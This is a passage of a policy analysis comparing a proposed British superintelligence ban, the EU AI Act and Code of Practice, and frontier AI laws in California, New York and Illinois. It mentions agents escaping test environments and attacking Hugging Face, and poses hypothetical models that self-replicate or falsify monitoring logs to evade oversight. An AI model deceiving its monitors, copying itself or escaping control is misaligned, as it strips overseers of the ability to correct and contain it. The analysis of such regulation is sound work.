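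The rule on automated research is more careful than the American one, which might cover any AI that greatly accelerates research. The British bill would forbid attempts to have AI do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI influences the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. Anthropic could probably continue most of its present work if its staff approved each stage. But even nominal approval might make the work legal, because the bill disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement only when it defines the forbidden skills, and has no such test for the approval of research.

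### Penalties and powers

An individual could go to prison for life for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or for pursuing automated AI research. Recklessness would be enough for the development offence, and a court would presume a substantial risk if the defendant's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. One with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore pay £1 billion, and if it carried on, a daily fine of up to

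0.05 × £10 billion / 365 ≈ £1.4 million.

The daily fine could not exceed 5% of the company's average daily turnover, so the threat of prison would probably deter its directors more. After a conviction, the court would also have to order the relevant models, code and hardware destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

The bill handles accidental discoveries better than the American one appears to. The government would have to set up a scheme encouraging developers to report unintended results without fear of prosecution, provided they had taken the required precautions. Engineers would have a defence if they showed that they had not intended to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

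Inspectors could test a company's systems without letting the company watch or record the test, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. The Home Secretary could also issue a renewable order for a company to stop an activity for up to six months if a model's precursor skills were approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. This is also a kill-switch power, and it is broader than the amendment's because it covers unreleased models and could be used before any harm occurred, even if the company had broken no rule.

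The published draft still contains some errors. The section on penalties for ignoring the precautions refers to an offence in section 13(7), but that subsection requires the minister to review an assessment, and the offence is in section 13(9). Courts read criminal statutes strictly, so Parliament would have to correct the reference before anyone could rely on the penalty.

### The duty to seek a worldwide ban

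The offences would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. They might cover a team in London that designed a model and trained it on American servers, but the company could avoid the law by moving the team abroad. The bill would therefore oblige the government to seek an international agreement that banned superintelligence, restricted its precursors and provided for inspections. The government would have to convene a ministerial meeting on the risks at least every six months and report annually on its progress.

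A minister could meet this duty and still achieve nothing, since no law can make other countries agree. But each annual report would have to list the steps taken towards a treaty, which would make inaction visible. The British ban would start three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did, and the bill sets no condition for lifting it.

### The letter and the second reading

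Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP outside the government up to ten minutes to argue for a proposed law. Such bills seldom pass, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* gives the shortage of parliamentary time as the reason. Government business normally fills the Commons timetable, and private members' bills have priority on only 13 Fridays in a session. Bills whose sponsors won a place in a ballot go first on those days. If time runs out for a bill, a single MP can stop it from advancing without debate by calling "object". Lord Holmes's bill to regulate AI had its first reading in the Lords in March 2025 and went no further, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

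MPs use these bills mainly to draw attention to an issue, and Sobel's succeeded in that. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to pursue a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from several parties but made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's campaign, but the campaign's statement calls for "binding regulations" on the most powerful AI, a weaker demand than a ban.

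The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It had already said it was exploring narrower national security measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The bill was due for its second reading, its first full debate, on Friday 13 November. MPs apparently never reached it. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had co-sponsored the kill-switch amendment, planned to use that debate to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Backbench debates like this can put pressure on ministers but cannot change the law.

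Burnham has since moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI able to improve itself without people had come much closer in recent months. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact, none of which is a ban. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", which is close to what the rejected amendment would have prepared British data centres to do. The compact would need President Trump's agreement, and he has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

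## What the European Union's AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information and have a model taken off the market. The British government, by contrast, has sought more information about AI incidents but refused to create a new power to stop a system. The Commission's powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which is binding law in all 27 member states. Most regulators elsewhere had issued ethics guidelines or recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

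The Act requires companies to assess and reduce many of the dangers that the declarations would forbid them to create. It does not ban superintelligence and has no general requirement for off-switches.

| Demand in the declarations | Closest EU rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence for now | None | Never |
| An off-switch on powerful systems | A stop function on high-risk systems (Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
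| No self-replication, autonomous self-improvement or shutdown resistance | A duty to assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Independent review before development | Tests by outside experts, usually before release (Code of Practice) | Since a company signed the Code |

### Ten banned practices

Article 5 forbids companies to sell AI for certain purposes, and forbids anyone to use it for them. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025:

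- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as religion
- most live facial recognition by police in public places

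*Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, groups the practices banned by Article 5 into manipulation, exploitation, and social control or surveillance. All the bans concern what people do with a system, regardless of its general ability. A company could therefore train a superintelligence without breaching Article 5 and sell it for any purpose the article doesn't prohibit.

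Article 5's ban on deceptive techniques overlaps with the Beijing statement and with Sanders and Casar's bill, both of which would forbid some kinds of deception by AI. The ban applies only if the techniques distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A model that hides its abilities from a tester is therefore legal in the EU unless the deception leads to such harm.

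In July 2026 EU lawmakers added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). They came into force eleven months after the Commission opened an investigation into such images made with Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. Lawmakers can evidently extend Article 5 quickly, but here they could point to victims and existing products, which they would not be able to do for a ban on superintelligence.

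The new wording could still help anyone drafting a ban on self-replication, because the declarations left it unclear whether a developer's intentions matter. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, bars companies from selling a system intended to make the forbidden images. It also bars them from selling one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce those images. Companies remain free to develop the underlying technical ability.

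Applied to self-replication, this rule would allow the coding agent that starts ten approved helpers, provided its developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent unapproved copying. A developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody had asked for the ability to self-replicate. But the rule would apply only once a model was sold or used, so it would not cover a laboratory that lost control of a model during training.

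Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined the calls for pacing frontier models in September, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She cannot use the Act to impose a pause on the whole industry. Parliament and the member states would have to pass another law to do that.

### The stop button

Article 14 contains the Act's nearest equivalent to an off-switch requirement. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

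The reference to a safe state improves on the Declaration, which asks only for a prompt shutdown. If an AI system controlling a patient's insulin pump simply stopped, the pump might deliver no insulin or keep delivering the last dose. A safe state might be delivery at a fixed rate chosen by a doctor.

The rule is looser in other respects. It sets no time limit, and it requires that overseers be able to stop the system only where this is "appropriate and proportionate". The supplier of a program that ranks job applicants might argue that the program needs no instant stop because an employer can ignore the ranking. Article 14 also does not separately ban resisting shutdown, although a system that ignored its stop button would fail the requirement.

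The bigger difference is which systems the rule covers. The Declaration would require an off-switch on "powerful" systems, whereas the Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, border control and the running of power or water supplies. They also include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems that are themselves such products.

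A general-purpose model is not in itself high-risk, so Article 14 would not normally require a stop button for an agent that can write software, rent servers and break into computers. If another company built the same model into a hiring tool, the employer would have to be able to stop the tool, but nobody would have to be able to stop every instance of the model. Article 14 would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face either.

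A supplier also has some influence over whether its system counts as high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment, AI in a product has a safety function if the supplier intends it to prevent or reduce a danger to people or property, but not if the supplier intends it only for convenience or efficiency. For the sensitive uses, a supplier can exempt a system that meets certain conditions and that it judges to pose no significant risk. The supplier must document that judgement and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

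Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. It was due to apply to most of the sensitive uses in August 2026. The amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisors.

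The Commission has since recognised the first such standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. But according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), that standard covers quality management, so it doesn't specify what makes a stop button adequate.

### Systemic risk and self-replication

A different part of the Act covers self-replication and loss of control. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause development at the same threshold, while the EU lets companies continue but gives them extra duties.

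The company must first notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model's characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission decides, and can also add a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. This partly addresses the weakness of compute as a measure, since a model trained more efficiently can still be covered.

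The company then has four main duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text:

- It must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

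None of these mentions self-replication. Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, lists models "making copies of themselves" or training other models among the risks that international work has identified. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty or a ban. A regulator can therefore expect a company to consider self-replication, but cannot treat a model's ability to copy itself as illegal in itself.

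### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Independent experts drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. Signatories to its safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. The chapter therefore covers most of what the Declaration's clause on reckless architectures covers, but it imposes a duty to manage the risk instead of the Declaration's ban.

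Each signatory writes a safety framework in which it defines levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explains in advance which levels it considers acceptable. Before releasing a model, it compares the test results with those levels and leaves a margin for error. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, or withhold or withdraw the model. It sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

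*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The legal duties still apply to Meta. Under Article 55, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

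The difference between the Act and the Code affects how much the Commission can enforce. According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 1 December 2026 that companies may not continue to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable. Companies that signed the Code have promised not to do so. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the risk, but does not explicitly require them to stop development. Virkkunen could argue that stopping is sometimes the only adequate mitigation, but if a company had not signed the Code, she would probably have to win that argument in court.

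### Enforcement powers

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

The AI Office can now ask a company for documents and information, and the Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or source code.

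The Commission can then ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request" for all of these, but a company that refuses can face a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover exceeds

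€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million.

The Commission can fine a company for negligence, so it need not prove that the company meant to break the rules. These provisions don't allow prison sentences, but the American and British superintelligence bills would.

These powers suit an investigation better than an emergency. Article 93 sets no deadline for a company to comply, and separate rules that came into force on 10 August 2026 entitle a company facing a fine to see the file and answer the preliminary findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out this procedure, which protects companies from arbitrary penalties but is too slow to stop an attack under way.

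### A model that can copy itself

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion has signed the Code. It trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell access to it in the EU. Its staff run a full set of replication tests on the model. When told to copy itself, the model obtains its own parameters, rents a server and starts a working copy in 30 of 100 attempts.

Nothing in the Act makes this model illegal. The company has to do the following:

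1. It notifies the Commission that the model has passed 10^25 operations.
2. It compares the test result with the limit in its own framework. If it had set the limit at 10%, it must hold the model back or make it safer. If it had set the limit at 50%, it can treat the risk as acceptable.
3. It adds safeguards, such as better protection for the parameters and a block on renting servers without approval. It then tests the model again.
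4. It normally has outside experts test the model too, and reports the results and its reasoning to the AI Office. It can then start selling without waiting for permission.
5. It monitors the model after release. If the model copies itself out of the company's control, the Code requires a first report within five days, or within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

The second step depends on limits that each company sets for itself, so two competitors could reach opposite conclusions from identical results. Both could have followed the Code if they had given reasonable grounds for their limits.

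The Commission does not have to accept either conclusion. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can formally alert it about a model. Bengio is a member of the panel, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. One of the most prominent signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence can therefore help to start an investigation. The Office could ask for the test records, consult a board of national representatives and then run its own evaluation.

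If the Office's testers also got the model to copy itself and found the safeguards weak, they might have the "serious and substantiated concern" that Article 93 requires before the Commission can demand mitigation. The Commission could ask for a block on server rentals, for instance, or for the model's withdrawal from the EU market. The company could offer commitments, which the Commission could make binding before closing the case. If it refused to act, it could face a fine of up to

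0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

which it could challenge in the EU's courts.

Withdrawing a model would work in Europe only if it ran on the company's own servers, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. Article 93 also doesn't mention destroying a model, so the company could probably keep using the withdrawn model for research in the United States. A copy that escaped there could still reach European computers.

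### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of the requests seem to have concerned training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions on security, outside testing and monitoring for developers of some of the most advanced models, and another for more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

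In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time companies got their most advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall them in extreme cases. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

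Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

By early December the Commission had not announced any fines for breaching these duties or the withdrawal of any model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and requesting information is the normal first step. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also reports criticism of the pace and resourcing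 of enforcement.

The EU, however, faces political pressure not to fine American companies. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American, so almost any large fine under the AI Act risks a similar reaction.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

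The Act may not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious incident of the summer. It excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Some lawyers conclude that it did not cover the unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

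The official's reading makes sense as policy. Without it, a company that failed to contain a dangerous model could avoid the rules because it had not yet put the model on sale. The legal text supports this reading less clearly. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a court may have to decide whether the exclusion applies.

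Models that companies keep for their own use raise a similar problem. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model used internally sometimes does not count as being on the market, but that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act would therefore probably cover a frontier model used in a company's Paris office. It is much less clear whether the Act would cover a model that automates research only in San Francisco, even though such research might be where autonomous self-improvement begins.

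### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The Act is stronger than a declaration's ban in several ways. A named authority can demand evidence, test a model and impose a fine, and leading companies have already had to answer its questions. Enforcement does not require a definition of superintelligence or proof that a developer wanted a system to copy itself. If that ability appears unexpectedly in testing, the company has to deal with it. The Commission can also act before anyone has been harmed, which the federal AI Kill Switch Act would often not allow.

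This advantage over a declaration would shrink if a legislature passed a ban with its own inspectors and penalties. Such a ban would specify what companies may not build, whereas under the Code companies decide how much risk is too much. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody holds them accountable for these choices. Stuart Russell supported an open letter to EU leaders objecting that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

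The objection is fair but easy to overstate, because a company's limit does not bind the Commission and signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act. If a company decided that a 50% chance of self-replication was acceptable, the AI Office could disagree and ask the company to withdraw the model. But the Office would have to justify its decision without a published limit of its own, against a company that knows the model much better, so officials may well leave a doubtful case alone.

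Several proposals would help officials assess AI companies. Martino Lena suggests a public classification of the choices companies make, which would let officials compare them without dictating any particular choice. The open letter calls for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, wants the AI Office to use publicly supported European computing centres for its own checks, and said that governments could not let technology companies decide how much risk societies can bear, according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου*.

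Better information would help officials challenge a bad decision, but companies could still choose different limits. The Commission could publish a common limit, such as a set of replication tasks, a number of attempts and a pass rate above which it would expect a company to withhold a model. This would remove the advantage that a company now gains by choosing a lenient limit. Companies would object that the tests are too crude to decide whether a product may go on sale, although they already use similar tests to make that decision themselves.

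## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Like the EU's Code of Practice, the laws let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, but they give officials far less power to challenge that decision. None of them bans superintelligence or any other kind of system, or requires an off-switch.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
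|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

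### Who the laws cover

The three laws share most of their definitions. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The vetoed SB 1047 used the same threshold.

The count includes later rounds of training. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total would be

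8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

and the laws would cover the model.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York at first defined large developers by computing power but switched to revenue in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As under the AI Kill Switch Act, a laboratory with a powerful model but little revenue would be exempt from most duties. It would still have to report serious incidents in California, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

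### What companies must write down

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, and how it decides whether to release a model or make extensive internal use of it.

The laws address loss of control in their definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control" of its developer or user. The laws do not mention self-replication, but a model that copied itself beyond its developer's reach would surely be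 evading control.

The framework must also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, including the risk that such a model gets around oversight. In California, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of these risks, normally every three months. The state laws have an advantage here over the EU's AI Act and the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which are both weak on unreleased models.

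A company must follow its own framework, so a promise in it, such as a promise to maintain an off-switch, is legally enforceable. For example, if a framework says staff will shut down any agent within an hour of its leaving a test environment, and they let one run for a day, the attorney general could sue for a fine. But no law requires the company to make that promise, and it can withdraw it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

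### The prohibition that New York dropped

Of the three states, New York came closest to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The prohibition would have applied only when a company released a model, so it would not have stopped anyone from building one.

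Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original text and replaces it with a version that has no such ban. The maximum fines also fell. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

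"Unreasonable risk" is vague, but courts apply similar wording in ordinary negligence cases. It would have allowed a judge to consider whether a model was too dangerous to release, whereas the amended act limits the judge to whether the company published, reported and did what it was supposed to.

The new text still has one sentence worded like a prohibition, under which no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is about one minute's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Illinois has a similar rule. For now these rules only require registration, though a legislature that wanted to license frontier models could start by adding conditions to them.

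### A model that evades its controls

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion gives a new frontier model an ordinary programming test on a closed network in California. On 1 March the model writes false entries in the monitoring log and reaches the internet while those entries mislead the monitor. Staff discover this on 10 March, and nobody has been hurt.

Under SB 53 this is a "critical safety incident" if three things are true:

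- The model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- The test was not designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way the model did it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first two conditions are clearly met. The company must judge the third, and a model that can hide from its monitor and reach the internet probably meets it. The company must then report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of the discovery, by 25 March. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for instance because the model had broken into a hospital's network, the company would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. In New York and Illinois the ordinary deadline would be about 13 March.

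The duty to report would not apply if the staff had set up the test to see whether the model would deceive them. It would also not apply if the model had escaped through a software fault without deceiving anyone, because the law treats loss of control as an incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. Yet such an escape would be just as useful a warning. No injuries are known from the July break-in at Hugging Face, so SB 53 probably required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls.

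The model's behaviour is not itself an offence. If the company concealed the incident, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the failure to report. A misleading public statement or a breach of the company's own framework would be a separate violation, with the same maximum. The company's revenue per hour is

$20 billion / 8,760 ≈ $2.3 million,

so it would earn back a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes. Even a company just above the $500 million threshold would need less than 18 hours. The EU's maximum for the larger company would be $600 million.

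Bad publicity might deter a company more than the fine, but California keeps incident reports out of its public records. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined information instead. Employees may be the most likely to expose a concealed incident. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation, and large developers must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

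### Auditing in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Large developers will need one every year from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, but the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

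An auditor with this access could find out whether a company had run the tests it described, which officials in California and New York cannot easily do. But the auditor only measures compliance and cannot set a stricter limit. If a company set itself a lenient limit on self-replication and kept to it, the auditor would confirm that it had complied. If the company released a model that exceeded its own limit, the auditor would report a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine.

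The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further for the very largest developers. Licensed organisations would judge whether a company's framework was adequate, and would report at least every six months. They would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about that, but at least the company would not be making the judgement itself.

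Two bills from California's 2025–26 session also deal with outside checks on AI. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in February 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, introduced the same month, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. In those versions, neither bill would have banned any AI system or required an off-switch.

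### The threat from Washington

A valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. Congress could therefore override all three state laws at once, and large parts of the technology industry want a single national standard instead of state rules.

The first serious attempt was a clause in a 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Its supporters later shortened the ban to five years and limited it to states seeking federal broadband grants (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Many senators worried about losing state laws on child safety and copyright, so the vote does not show that they supported rules on frontier models.

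President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order could not itself repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

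Political pressure has had more effect. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill had passed a House committee unanimously but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

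In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would have applied to state laws "regulating artificial intelligence model development" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), which would probably have included a state ban on building superintelligence. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

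The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with a narrower clause. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of all three state laws. A state ban on a type of AI system falls outside those areas, so it might survive. On 19 November Trahan proposed a further change that would let the federal law override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. As of 29 November, she had not released the full text.

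As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts the three laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Their 56 Senate seats will be enough to block a broad freeze but short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto a strict federal law.

The industry's main argument is that companies cannot follow dozens of inconsistent laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said the cost falls hardest on small businesses. The complaint is reasonable about AI law in general, since CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but it is weak against the California, New York and Illinois laws. These share their definitions, impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and let officials accept an equivalent federal incident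 report. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours would also meet California's ordinary deadline.

### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of disclosure laws think governments need evidence before they can regulate well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build that evidence without halting development of a valuable technology. Later laws are stricter in some respects. New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification. If this trend continues, a later law could forbid companies to exceed common limits.

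The opposite view is that disclosure laws take the place of prohibitions. California enacted SB 53 a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #63* calls the new law SB 1047's "weaker sequel". New York gave up its ban on deployment in the negotiation that brought its act closer to California's. Once such a law exists, politicians can claim to have dealt with the danger, and companies can offer to accept the same duties nationally in exchange for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a safety group, that the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

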